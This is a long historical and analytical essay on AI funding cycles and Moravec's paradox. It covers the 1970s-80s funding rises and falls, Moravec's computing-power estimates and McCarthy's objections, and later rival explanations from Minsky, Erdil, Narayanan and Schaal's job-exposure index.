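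In *Chess as the Drosophila of artificial intelligence*, McCarthy wrote in 1982 that research sponsors were "over-sensitive" to possible charges of wasting money on chess. He mentioned Senator William Proxmire, who was famous for ridiculing government-funded research he considered wasteful, but he knew of no case in which Proxmire or anyone else had attacked chess research. By his account, chess lost support because officials were afraid of looking foolish, while the programs were getting better every year. McCarthy thought this might partly explain the sporting motives he complained of in chess programmers. He was not a neutral witness, since he wanted sponsors to pay for more chess research.

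### Whether there was a first AI winter

Many accounts call the years from 1974 to 1980 the first AI winter, meaning a period in which funding for AI and interest in it fall sharply after disappointed expectations. Haigh denies that there was one. He looked at the membership of SIGART, the AI group of the main American society for computing:

| Year | SIGART members |
|---|---|
| 1969 | about 620 |
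| 1973 | 1,241 |
| 1978 | 3,500 |

The group grew by about 23% a year, much faster than the society as a whole, during what should have been its worst period. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became more common in books throughout the 1970s.

These figures clearly show that interest did not fall. They are much weaker evidence about funding, because a student could join SIGART without a grant or equipment such as a robot or a PDP-10. Haigh accepts that the few laboratories with large DARPA contracts may have suffered. Their members wrote most of the memoirs, which could explain why people in the field remember the whole decade as a bad one.

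The loss of funding seems better described as several separate cuts. American machine translation lost its funding after 1966, British basic research after 1973, and American robotics and speech research in the early and middle 1970s. Work on seeing, hearing and moving, the areas where machines were doing worst, suffered most. But expert systems, which did not have to see or move, were attracting growing attention.

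### Expert systems, the Fifth Generation and Strategic Computing

An expert system applies rules obtained from specialists to a narrow subject. DENDRAL, which a Stanford group started in 1965 and worked on for almost ten years, deduced the structure of organic molecules from laboratory measurements. Lighthill praised it as an excellent example of a program that succeeded through detailed knowledge of one problem. MYCIN, also from Stanford, helped doctors diagnose blood infections. Companies spent heavily on expert systems in the 1980s, partly to preserve the knowledge of employees who were about to retire.

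Competition from Japan also gave the American and British governments a new reason to spend. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year program to build computers that could carry out many steps of logical reasoning at once. It cost about $400 million. American and British officials feared that Japan would take over the computer industry as it had taken much of the market for cars and electronics. Britain brought back large-scale AI research through its Alvey Programme, and in 1983 DARPA announced the Strategic Computing Program, with a planned budget of $1 billion over ten years.

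DARPA chose three applications for its Strategic Computing program to interest the armed services. The Air Force would get an assistant for pilots, the Navy a system for managing air battles, and the Army a vehicle that drove itself. The National Research Council contrasts the program with the Apollo moon program, which relied mostly on established science. Strategic Computing needed fundamental advances, and its managers had to produce them in time for public milestones.

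The money came quickly. These are the totals for federal spending on AI research, in millions of dollars:

| Year | Without Strategic Computing | With Strategic Computing |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 57 | 106 |
| 1985 | 94 | 157 |
| 1986 | 136 | 252 |
| 1987 | 165 | 257 |
| 1988 | 159 | 274 |

Researchers who remembered the 1970s were uneasy about the boom. According to the encyclopedia article *AI winter*, the term, a comparison with nuclear winter, first appeared in 1984 at a public debate during the annual meeting of the American AI association. Minsky and another researcher warned that people in the field would become pessimistic, the press would follow, and funders would then cut their support.

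### The fall after 1987

Federal spending, including Strategic Computing, was higher than ever in 1988, and DARPA's own total rose from about $180 million to $187 million, so the table doesn't show a collapse that year. But DARPA's basic research in AI fell from $44 million to $36 million, while its applied research grew. The agency was still paying for AI but wanted something it could use.

The clearest collapse was in the commercial market for Lisp machines, expensive computers designed to run Lisp, the programming language McCarthy had created for AI. Several companies sold them, but the market disappeared after Sun Microsystems and others brought out ordinary workstations that could do the same work for less. The market would have disappeared even if expert systems had done everything their sellers promised, because customers could run them on the cheaper workstations.

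Expert systems also disappointed customers. McCarthy called them "brittle" because a small change in knowledge or practice could make one useless. Companies that understood these limits kept using them, and by 1997 more than 12,000 were in operation. The expert systems boom had followed Lighthill's advice to build specialized programs with plenty of human knowledge, but it still ended badly, so avoiding general intelligence did not prevent overselling.

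The large Strategic Computing projects also had trouble meeting their milestones. The Army's vehicle followed a test road at walking pace in 1985 and got faster over the next two years. But it was still far from being usable by soldiers, and DARPA dropped it at the end of the decade. Federal money for advanced computing moved toward problems such as weather prediction. The Fifth Generation project ended in 1992 with working parallel computers that few people wanted to buy. The annual budget for DARPA's information sciences program, which included its basic AI research, fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996.

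Disappointed expectations were an important cause of this decline in funding, together with cheaper workstations. They had less to do with the earlier increase in funding, which owed a lot to fear of Japanese competition.

### Robotics investment in 2025 and 2026

Private investors now pay for much of the work on robots. Figure, a California company that makes humanoid robots, announced in September 2025 that it had raised more than $1 billion at a valuation of $39 billion, up from $2.6 billion in February 2024. Skild AI, a Pittsburgh company that develops software for controlling many kinds of robots, announced in January 2026 that it had raised about $1.4 billion at a valuation of more than $14 billion. Together the two companies raised about $2.4 billion in five months, while the whole ten-year plan for Strategic Computing would have cost roughly $3.2 billion in 2025 prices.

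These figures fit the early part of the pattern well. When a company's value rises fifteenfold in nineteen months, investors, like DARPA in 1983, are paying for what they expect robots to do rather than for what the company's robots already earn.

A sharp fall is less certain. According to Haigh, early AI depended so much on a few government agencies because a handful of laboratories did most of the work, needed expensive computers, and had little to sell. Robotics companies still need a great deal of computing, but they have many investors in several countries, so no single official could do to them what the Science Research Council did to Edinburgh. But private investors can leave faster than a government can cancel a ten-year program, as the makers of Lisp machines found. The companies are safest if they can sell useful robots before their investors lose patience, which the researchers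 of the 1970s had no chance to do.

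## Moravec's observation and his explanation of it

Hans Moravec gave two explanations for why computers played chess so much better than they could see. The first was that seeing takes an enormous amount of calculation, and the computers of the 1970s were far too slow for it. The second was that evolution has made people so good at seeing and moving that they don't notice how much is involved. These are separate claims, though writers often merge them. Seeing might take a lot of calculation whatever its evolutionary history, and an engineer can't work out from the age of a skill how fast a computer has to be to perform it.

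### The observation

In 1978, Moravec named seeing, hearing and common sense as the most disappointing areas. His best-known statement came ten years later in *Mind Children*, where he wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old.

Checkers was a safe example because Samuel's program clearly played at least as well as an ordinary adult. Moravec had overrated the program in 1978, when he thought it could occasionally beat champions, but that is a much higher standard.

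The 1978 list includes hearing and common sense but not movement, while the 1988 sentence covers only perception and movement. Different evidence would therefore count against each version. For example, a computer that understood speech perfectly but could not cross a room would be an exception to the 1978 version but a good example of the 1988 one.

Moravec gave another illustration in *The Universal Robot* (1991). Carnegie Mellon University, where he then worked, had built two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level if somebody typed in the moves. The best robotics could offer for finding and moving the pieces, he wrote, was a complicated and unreliable machine.

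### The 1976 estimate

In May 1976, Moravec tried to work out how far his computer at Stanford fell short of human vision. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (Moravec, 1976), he counted simple operations on pictures. One such operation subtracts the average brightness of the surrounding points from the brightness of each point in a picture, which makes edges stand out.

He estimated how many of these the human visual system performs:

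1. About a million fibers run through the optic nerve, so he treated each image as a picture with a million points.
2. The visual part of the brain's cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that carries out one simple operation. He therefore assumed that it performs a thousand operations on each picture.
3. The eye can handle about ten pictures a second.

This gives 1,000 × 10 = 10,000 operations a second, each on a million points. A PDP-10 needed at least 10 seconds for one operation on a picture of 256 by 256 points, which is about a sixteenth of a million. A full million points would take 160 seconds. The computer was therefore too slow by a factor of

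10,000 × 160 = 1,600,000

Moravec then reduced the gap to 100,000 because a program could skip some operations on some parts of the picture.

The weakest step is the figure of a thousand operations per picture, because it assumes that the cortex calculates as intensively as the retina. If the cortex performs only ten operations per picture, the gap is 16,000, or 1,000 after the same reduction, and a computer a thousand times too slow still can't guide a moving robot. The exact figure was therefore very uncertain, but the conclusion that a PDP-10 could not see at human speed was fairly safe.

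He also made an estimate from neurons. He assumed that a person has 40 billion of them and that each can switch between firing and not firing about once a millisecond, which makes 40 trillion changes a second. For the PDP-10, he counted how many different instructions it could carry out in a microsecond and got at most 27 million bits a second. By this estimate, the brain is about 1.5 million times as powerful as the PDP-10.

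In 1978 he wrote that he had derived the factor of one million in two different ways. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the first estimate covers only vision and the second covers the whole nervous system. When he corrected the PDP-10's figure for sequences of instructions that lead to the same result, it fell to 8.5 million bits a second, which raises the second factor to nearly five million. His measure also counts unpredictable changes whether or not they are useful, so a machine that only tossed 40 billion coins every millisecond would score as high as a brain.

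Moravec compared AI to early aviation. Aircraft designers with weak engines had to get the aerodynamics almost perfect, but "with enough power anything will fly". He thought researchers were wasting years looking for methods that used little computing power and might not exist, when "known brute force solutions to most AI problems" only needed faster computers.

### McCarthy's comments

John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser, generally doubted the essay's conclusions in a page of notes he wrote about two weeks later, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He thought the ideas of the time might not produce human-level intelligence or vision even on computers a billion times as powerful. He also thought existing computers could achieve human-level intelligence and "perhaps human-level vision" if programmed well enough. But he conceded that the shortest path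 to AI might well include the millionfold increase Moravec was asking for.

Several of McCarthy's notes respond to Moravec's claims about animals. Moravec had argued that intelligence might be easier to build than people assumed, because it had evolved independently in octopuses, birds and mammals. He described an octopus that worked out how to uncork a fishbowl with a lobster inside, and noted that evolution had got from lifeless matter to a technological civilization in only two billion years. McCarthy replied that most of this time apparently went into the lower levels, perhaps into cells so simple that they had no sex. He was also unimpressed that all larger animals have networks of neurons, because evolution can't reach every possible design. Moravec had doubted that modern humans were the most intelligent individual animals, but McCarthy thought they probably were. He called Moravec's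 speculation about a battle of wits between sperm whales and giant squid "far out".

His most important objection was to the claim that brute-force solutions were known. He called it "simply false" and used Moravec's own figures to show how anybody could test it. To process one picture as fully as the human visual system does, a PDP-10 would need a thousand operations at 160 seconds each, which is 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. The newer KL-10 would take 32,000 seconds, so Moravec could start the program in the evening and find out the next morning what was in the picture.

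A working program still works on a slow computer, but takes longer. If researchers had known how to make a computer see by brute force, they could have shown a program that took two days to correctly list the furniture in a photograph of an ordinary room, but nobody had such a program.

Moravec kept the sentence about brute force in the 1978 version, but he also described a problem that McCarthy's arithmetic leaves out. His robot program took several minutes to process each picture, and he often needed tens of pictures to tell whether a change had improved the program, so one test took hours. He thought ideas such as taking pictures at shorter intervals were almost certain to help, and some needed very little programming. But they would have made the program 10 or 100 times slower, so a test would have taken days or weeks.

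At McCarthy's 44 hours per picture, a test on 30 pictures would take about 55 days, so a researcher could try only six or seven ideas a year. A single picture with a million points, at one byte each, would also fill about 85% of the PDP-10's memory. McCarthy was right that nobody knew how to make a computer see by brute force but, as Moravec argued, nobody was likely to find out on such slow computers.

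### From the retina to the whole brain

In the mid-1980s Moravec redid the calculation more carefully, starting with the retina. This thin sheet of nerve tissue is one of the best-understood parts of the nervous system, and robot vision programs do some of the same work. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gives the later version. Each of the million fibers leaving the retina signals an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image, about ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. To match the retina, a computer would therefore have to carry out

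1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 1 billion instructions a second

or 1,000 MIPS. The human brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec put the whole brain at 100 million MIPS.

The figure for the retina is much better than anything in the 1976 essay, because programmers could count the instructions in real programs that did a similar job. Scaling up from the retina to the brain is still a guess, since it assumes that a cubic centimeter of brain does as much useful calculation as a cubic centimeter of retina. Moravec described the retina as less than a centimeter square and half a millimeter thick. A retina exactly a centimeter square would fit into a 1,500-cubic-centimeter brain 30,000 times, not 100,000.

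The estimate also depends on whether he scaled by volume or by number of neurons. In *Mind Children* he used the number of neurons and got 10 million MIPS. He later switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and this raised the estimate tenfold. With the neuron counts in the 1998 paper, 100 million for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, the older method would give 1 million MIPS.

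If computers double in power every one to two years, a hundredfold error in the estimate moves the forecast date by only 7 to 13 years.

Moravec also had evidence from thirty years of robot vision. The table gives the computing power that he thought different visual tasks needed:

| MIPS | What a vision program can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Track a white line or spot |
| 10 | Follow a patch with a complicated pattern of grays |
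| 100 | Follow a road |
| 1,000 | Get a rough three-dimensional sense of its surroundings |
| 10,000 | Find three-dimensional objects in clutter |

Programmers also got better over those thirty years, so the table can't show how much of the improvement came from speed. Moravec based the last row on programs that could find objects in clutter in about an hour at 10 MIPS. A computer a thousand times as fast would run them in a few seconds. So by the 1990s researchers had some programs of the kind McCarthy had asked for in 1976, which worked and were merely slow.

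### Deep Blue as a check

Moravec used Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov to check his estimate of the brain's computing power, 100 million MIPS. He reckoned that Deep Blue's special chips processed chess moves as fast as a general-purpose computer of 3 million MIPS would, which is about 1/30 of that estimate. Kasparov was probably the best player ever, but human brains did not evolve for chess, so Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about 1/30 of his brain's power to the game. If so, the two should have played about equally well, as they nearly did.

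This check is weak because Moravec had no separate measurement of how efficiently Kasparov's brain played chess. He got 1/30 by dividing one of his figures by the other. The estimate in *Mind Children* would have given an efficiency of about a third, and an estimate of a billion MIPS for the brain would have given 1/300. Neither seems less plausible than 1/30. Masters also consider far fewer positions than Deep Blue did, so we can't infer from the number it examined how much calculation went on in Kasparov's head.

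### How the dates moved

In a 2004 note on the Carnegie Mellon University website, Moravec described how his expectations had changed. The table lists these expectations with the forecast from his 1976 essay.

| When he made the forecast | Power of the brain | What would provide it | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion operations a second | A million linked microprocessors, for a few billion dollars | about 1984 |
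| 1976 | about a million PDP-10s | Computers worth a million dollars | about 1986 |
| Late 1970s | no new figure | A supercomputer, with as much effort as went into weapons laboratories | late 1990s |
| 1988 | 10 trillion operations a second | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 100 trillion operations a second | A $1,000 personal computer | about 2030 |

Moravec's 1976 forecast was badly wrong. He thought $1,000 would already buy a small machine somewhat less powerful than a PDP-10. The price of a transistor had been falling tenfold every five years. He expected computing to get 100 times cheaper in the next five years, as manufacturers put processors into cars and washing machines, and then 10 times cheaper in the following five. That would cut the price of a million such machines from a billion dollars to a million by 1986, or $1 each. By Moravec's own account, a workstation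 as powerful as a PDP-10 still cost tens of thousands of dollars in the mid-1980s. The workstation's screen and other parts, which he had not included, can't account for most of a ten-thousandfold error.

Moravec's 1988 forecast was much better. By then he had collected the prices of calculating machines back to 1900, so he no longer had to rely on his expectations for a single boom. In *Mind Children* he predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would reach 10 trillion operations a second before 2010, and that a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030. In 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers and passed 10 trillion for about $6 million. Graphics cards that cost less than $1,000 passed it in the late 2010s, at least for simple arithmetic.

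These were forecasts of hardware. Moravec expected intelligence to follow soon after the hardware became cheap, but his dates for intelligence moved more than his dates for hardware. In Robot Books' *Interview with Hans Moravec* (1998), the interviewer pointed out that human-level robots had been forty years away in 1988 and were still forty years away ten years later, and asked whether they would be like fusion power, which always seems to be thirty years away. Moravec answered, "Patience," and added that fusion now seemed only ten years away, though it did not arrive in that time.

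### The evolutionary explanation

Even if Moravec's figures for the brain were exactly right, they would not explain why anyone had expected vision to be easy. For this he turned to evolution, which he had used in 1976 only to argue that intelligence could be built. In *The Universal Robot* he argued roughly as follows:

- For hundreds of millions of years, the survival of our ancestors depended on seeing and moving. Competition organized large parts of the brain efficiently for these tasks.
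- Everybody has these skills, and so do most animals, so people take them for granted.
- Rational thought of the kind people use in chess is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. The parts of the brain that do it are not well organized for it, and people are not very good at it.
- Until recently people had no competition in rational thought, so they did not notice how badly they did it.

In *Mind Children*, Moravec called abstract thought "a new trick" and said it seemed difficult only because people had not yet mastered it. On this account, how hard a task feels is a poor measure of how much calculation it requires.

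Multiplying two four-digit numbers on paper takes about 50 small steps. Finding the edges in a single glance takes 100 million instructions by Moravec's figures, or 100 seconds on a computer that carries out a million instructions a second.

| Task | Steps | Time for a person | Time for a 1-MIPS computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply two four-digit numbers | about 50 | about a minute | 0.00005 seconds |
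| Find the edges in one glance | 100 million | 0.1 seconds | 100 seconds |

Seeing takes a computer about two million times as much work as multiplication, but people find multiplication harder. Someone who judged by human effort would start by programming the computer to see and would expect multiplication to take longer.

Moravec's own example was the calculation of pi. In 1873 William Shanks published 707 digits after several years of calculating by hand, but a mistake made the digits after the 527th wrong. In 1989 a computer produced more than a billion digits. Moravec estimated that the average computer of 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about as capable as a person in narrow areas such as chess and proving theorems, and a million times less capable at perception, movement and common sense.

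Moravec's explanation concerns skills that evolution had a long time to improve, and it accounts for why people misjudged the order in which machines would learn things. It does not show that whatever is hard for people is easy for machines, or the reverse. Finding the best route through a large number of addresses is hard for both, and adding two and two is easy for both. Moravec needed his separate calculation about the retina to estimate how much computing power the evolved skills take.

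He also drew a practical conclusion. Since conventional AI had dealt with only about a millionth of the problem, he expected the fastest progress from robotics, which would add abilities in roughly the order that animals had acquired them. His schedule had four generations of robots:

| Years | What the robots would be able to do |
|---|---|
| 2000–2010 | Find their way around, handle most objects, clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals, but only by following fixed programs |
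| 2010–2020 | Learn from "pain" and "pleasure" signals, like a small mammal |
| 2020–2030 | Practice a task in a simulation before doing it |
| 2030–2040 | Reason, with programs that conventional AI researchers would have perfected in the meantime |

The first generation of robots did not arrive on time, and no robot sold in 2010 could cook a gourmet meal in an ordinary kitchen. Moravec had expected a billion operations a second to give first-generation robots roughly the brainpower of a reptile. By 2004, after raising his estimate of the human brain's computing power, he compared the same amount of computing to a guppy's brainpower.

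### Brooks and Pinker

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, reached a similar view of the field in "Elephants Don't Play Chess" (1990). He complained that conventional AI researchers demonstrated sophisticated reasoning in very simple domains and hoped that it would carry over to complicated ones. He preferred to start with simpler abilities that worked reliably in noisy, complicated surroundings. The title reflects his view that it is unfair to conclude that an elephant has no intelligence worth studying because it does not play chess.

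Brooks also argued from evolution in these years. Single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, vertebrates about 550 million years ago, and writing only in the last few thousand years. He inferred that reasoning and expert knowledge must be fairly simple once a creature can move around and react to its surroundings. McCarthy's reply to Moravec also applies to Brooks's argument. If the time evolution took were a good measure of difficulty, bacteria would be harder to imitate than eyes.

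Brooks disagreed with Moravec's view that robots mainly needed more computing power. His robots could run on small, cheap processors because they reacted directly to what they sensed instead of building a detailed model of the room. Their behavior was closer to an insect's than a person's, so they don't refute Moravec's figures, but they showed that a robot could move around a cluttered office with far less than 1,000 MIPS.

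The psychologist Steven Pinker restated the observation in *The Language Instinct* (1994). He wrote that the main lesson of 35 years of AI research was that "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard". His examples of easy problems were things a four-year-old can do, such as recognizing a face, lifting a pencil, walking across a room and answering a question. He predicted that machines would threaten the jobs of stock analysts, petrochemical engineers and parole board members, while gardeners, receptionists and cooks would be safe for decades. Herbert Simon had similarly expected in 1960 that people would keep their greatest advantage over machines in work on rough ground.

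Pinker's slogan is broader than anything Moravec wrote. Taken literally, it covers every problem, including those hard for both people and machines. People also find answering questions easy even though language evolved much later than vision, which fits badly with Moravec's evolutionary explanation.

### Moravec in 2026

A few years after publishing *ROBOT*, Moravec stopped giving talks and interviews and concentrated on Seegrid, a company he had founded to make industrial robots. In April 2026 he let a journalist visit him. Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese retelling of the interview, reports that he thought AI was broadly on the course he had predicted and did not have much further to go. He said his disagreement with McCarthy was the main reason he wrote books for the public. He had owned many robot vacuum cleaners and considered his latest the first to do what he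 had expected of such machines in the 1980s.

Moravec admitted that he had made one large mistake in expecting advanced AI to consist of modules that people designed for particular abilities. Large language models are instead neural networks, which develop their own structure as they learn from data. Geoffrey Hinton had worked on such networks at Carnegie Mellon in the 1980s, on the same corridor as Moravec, who dismissed them as an imitation of a structure that nobody understood. According to the article, critics had said much the same about Moravec's own comparisons between computers and brains.

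Moravec's earlier writing confirms this, though he was closer to right than the interview suggests. In 1991 he listed neural networks among the "well publicized fads" of the 1980s. But in the 1998 paper he noted that programs for reading print and recognizing speech had begun to learn from examples once computers passed about 100 MIPS, and he expected robots to learn most of what they knew. He imagined factories where supercomputers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the computer inside a robot, would do the training and then copy the results into every robot. He foresaw that learning would matter and roughly how companies would organize it, but not which kind of program would learn best.

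*30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (2026), which the writer Gwern prepared for an interview with Moravec, includes an AI-drafted question about whether McCarthy was simply wrong that existing computers were enough, or was right about theory and wrong about scale. The second answer seems closer to the truth. As McCarthy said, AI needed ideas that nobody had made work by 1976, but researchers needed much faster computers to find out which ideas worked.

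McCarthy may have been partly right about what a PDP-10 could run. A small neural network of the kind that runs on phones typically needs about 300 million multiplications to name the main object in a photograph. At a million multiplications a second, a PDP-10 would take five minutes, leaving aside its shortage of memory. But the network would first have to learn, and if that took three times as much work per photograph and a hundred passes through a million photographs, the same computer would need nearly 3,000 years. A program that can name one object in a photograph also can't do most of what a one-year-old does with her eyes.

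## Rival explanations, and how the observation has held up since 1988

Marvin Minsky explained the same mistake without estimating how much calculation any task required. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), he wrote that people are generally least aware of what their minds do best. Someone who multiplies 27 by 14 can list the steps afterward because she had to attend to each one, but she can't explain how she recognized her brother in a crowd. A researcher who counted only the steps he noticed would wrongly conclude that recognizing people takes hardly any.

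This is close to Moravec's point that people take their evolved skills for granted, but it doesn't depend on how old a skill is. Practiced readers stop noticing individual letters, although writing is only a few thousand years old.

Minsky's account works best for symbolic AI, where people write the programs by hand. A programmer who can't say how she recognizes a cat can't write rules for it. But she can still label ten thousand photographs of cats, and a program can learn from those. So his account explains much less about which skills learning programs would acquire first.

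*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to what people do badly, arguing that people think their intelligence is general because they can't perceive their blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, by many accounts the best chess player in history, is good at chess only compared with other people, and writing a program that beats him is no longer particularly difficult. This is a fair point about the word "hard", which usually means hard for people. But programmers took four decades to beat a world champion, and until then chess was not easy for machines in any ordinary sense.

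### How much people differ

In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) suggests that people judge a task's difficulty by how much better the best performers are than everyone else. Mathematics looks hard because the most productive mathematician may be ten times as productive as a typical one, while digesting lunch looks easy because nobody has a metabolism ten times as efficient as other people's. If a skill has been evolving for a very long time and matters a lot for survival, nearly everyone will have a version close to the best available.

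Both conditions have to hold. Basic communication is old, but computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil's explanation is that an animal gains little from communicating well while others communicate badly, so evolution did not improve the skill much until recently.

Erdil also concludes that evolution designed the brain's layout and its methods of learning, and that each person learns the rest. This corrects a common picture of evolution's role, which Moravec expressed when he wrote that the brain's sensory and motor areas encode a billion years of experience. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, which would take roughly 100 terabytes to store at one byte each. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, or 750 megabytes at two bits each (Erdil gives 400). That is more than 100,000 times too small to specify the connections one by one.

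Current AI systems train on more data than a person receives in a lifetime, and by his estimate they also use more computing power. If they still see or move worse than people, the brain must have better algorithms for those skills. He expects machines to catch up first where evolution has done little to improve human skill and data is plentiful. His examples in December 2024 were the abstract parts of mathematics and research, software engineering, art that needs no physical skill, and parts of senior management. He expected car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to keep their jobs longer.

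The argument's weak point is that it uses variation in performance to measure evolutionary history. Adults hardly differ at adding two and two because the task is too simple for anyone to do better, not because arithmetic evolved over millions of years. Erdil himself treats variation as one signal among many.

### Training data and automatic checking

Two other accounts concern the task rather than the person doing it. One is that machines learn fastest where people have left many recorded examples. Billions of pages of text were online before anybody trained a language model on them, but nobody had recorded the forces in their fingers while drying a glass. *Metis AI* (Li, 2026) cites an estimate that language models have 120,000 times as much training data as robots.

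The other is that machines do best in closed domains, where a program can check the result automatically. The result of a chess game is known as soon as the game ends, but a judgment on a legal argument written by a program may take months, and the judge may have decided on other grounds. Li's example is planning treatment for a 72-year-old with lung cancer whose family disagrees about how aggressive the treatment should be. All the information fits on a screen, but no program can check whether the plan is right, because the people involved disagree about what "right" means.

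| Account | What machines should manage early | What they should manage late |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness (Minsky) | Tasks people can explain step by step | Tasks people do without noticing how |
| Variation (Erdil) | Tasks at which the best people far outdo the rest | Tasks nearly everybody does about equally well |
| Training data | Tasks with many recorded examples | Tasks people have seldom recorded |
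| Automatic checking | Tasks with a quick, reliable test of success | Tasks whose results people must judge or wait for |

Every explanation predicts, at least roughly, that machines would master chess early and clearing a table late. The contrast Moravec noticed in the 1970s therefore can't show which explanation is right. To decide between them, we need tasks on which their predictions differ.

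### Newell's "myth"

Allen Newell rejected the observation five years before *Mind Children* appeared. In *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence* (1983), he reviewed the disputes that had divided researchers since the field began. In one, which he dated to 1955–1965, researchers who wrote problem-solving programs, as he did, separated from those who built pattern-recognition machines, such as Frank Rosenblatt with his perceptrons.

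Newell wrote that researchers working on problem solving considered recognition relatively trivial. He said this attitude gave rise to a myth that machines could fairly easily take over people's higher reasoning but not the abilities people share with animals. According to the myth, recognition was the foundation of intelligence and problem solving was an "add-on".

In context, this remark is about professional rivalry. Newell seems to mean that the idea appealed to people whose work others looked down on, which may be true but doesn't make the idea false. He offered no evidence against it and warned readers that he was a partisan in parts of this history. Elsewhere in the essay he wrote that early AI programs could prove theorems and play chess but could not do the supposedly trivial things people call common sense, which is much of what Moravec had observed.

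The passage is more useful for its dates. If Newell remembered correctly, researchers were already discussing the reversal by the early 1960s, when Moravec was a child or a teenager. Newell also recalled that in 1971 the organizers of the main international AI conference decided to stop accepting papers purely on pattern recognition, which was one of the things the field's machines did worst.

### The tasks that nobody mentions

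Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, has made a better objection. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), he points out that nobody has ever tested the claim that what is hard for people is easy for machines and vice versa. A test would need a sample of tasks and a measure of how hard each one is for people and for machines. Researchers instead think of examples, and the examples that come to mind are the interesting ones.

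| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Playing tic-tac-toe; judging how bright a picture is | Playing soccer |
| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Predicting stock prices or hit songs; reading undeciphered scripts |

Programmers solve thousands of tasks like those in the top left cell every day, and this work attracts little attention. Serious researchers mostly avoid the bottom right cell because they expect to make no progress. That cell also includes thousands of problems that computer scientists call NP-complete, such as deciding whether a delivery route shorter than a given length exists. They have strong mathematical reasons to expect that no fast exact method exists for these problems. In the other two cells, people and machines have opposite strengths.

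We can work out how much this matters. Let *a* be the number of tasks that are easy for both, *d* the number that are hard for both, and *b* and *c* the numbers that are easy only for people and only for machines. The correlation between the two kinds of difficulty is

*r* = (*ad* − *bc*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*))

With made-up numbers, it comes out like this:

| Tasks counted | Easy for both | Easy only for people | Easy only for machines | Hard for both | Correlation |
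|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 tasks, evenly spread | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| The same, leaving out the two dull cells | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | −1 |
| 400 tasks, mostly alike for both | 150 | 50 | 50 | 150 | +0.5 |
| The same, forgetting nine in ten of the dull ones | 15 | 50 | 50 | 15 | −0.54 |

In the last two rows, people and machines mostly find the same things hard, but a researcher who forgets most of the dull tasks will conclude the opposite.

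This is a convincing argument against the popular slogan, including Steven Pinker's version of it. It is a much weaker objection to what Moravec wrote in 1988, which compared only a few named skills. It also cannot explain the surprise. Papert chose the task for the 1966 summer vision project because he thought a group could make real progress on it in two months, not because machines had already failed at it.

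Narayanan also considers the evolutionary explanation highly dubious. He suspects that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill, since it builds on what animal brains have done for hundreds of millions of years. He also thinks the paradox misleads people about the future. Those who believe reasoning is easy for machines expect superhuman scientists and executives soon, while those who believe robotics is hard assume manual jobs are safe. He calls the assumption about manual jobs "false comfort", because a breakthrough in robotics could come at any time.

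### An index of job exposure

A fair test would need a list of tasks compiled for another purpose, such as O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes what people do in more than 900 occupations. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) used about 19,000 of its task descriptions to estimate which jobs are most open to automation. Schaal based the index on Erdil's essay and wanted it to depend on lasting features of the work, not on what AI could do in 2025.

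Three AI models (OpenAI's o4-mini, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash) gave each task a score of 0, 1 or 2 on four factors, where 2 meant most open to automation:

- how much trained workers differ in performance (more difference scores higher);
- how many digital examples of the task exist;
- how little tacit knowledge it takes, meaning skill that people acquire through experience and can't easily put into words;
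- how small the human brain's advantage is, for instance because the task needs no physical handling.

Schaal averaged the four scores for each task, then averaged those results across the job, counting core tasks twice. Suppose a job has one core task that scores 2, 2, 0 and 2, for an average of 1.5, and one minor task that scores 1, 1, 1 and 0, for an average of 0.75. The job's score is (2 × 1.5 + 0.75) / 3 = 1.25.

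Management, technical and scientific jobs scored highest on the index, and maintenance, farming and construction jobs scored lowest. Online merchants were at the top, and riggers and power-line installers were near the bottom. Better-paid jobs tended to score higher. The index correlated at 0.72 with a well-known one by Eloundou and colleagues, who had asked whether a language model could halve the time a task takes. It correlated negatively with three indices from before language models.

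Schaal describes the results as consistent with Moravec's paradox, but his instructions to the models made that almost inevitable. He told them that large differences between workers suggest a task "may be easier to systematize", and that tasks with a lot of physical handling, such as repairing plumbing, should score 0 on the last factor. The index therefore shows what Erdil's theory implies for each job, which is useful if the theory is right, but it doesn't test the theory.

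Variation in people's results can be a poor guide to how easily a task can be automated. Schaal's instructions gave trading strategies for financial markets the top score because traders' returns differ hugely, but Narayanan puts predicting stock prices among the tasks that are hard for everybody. Traders' returns can differ because of luck, which doesn't make trading easier to automate.

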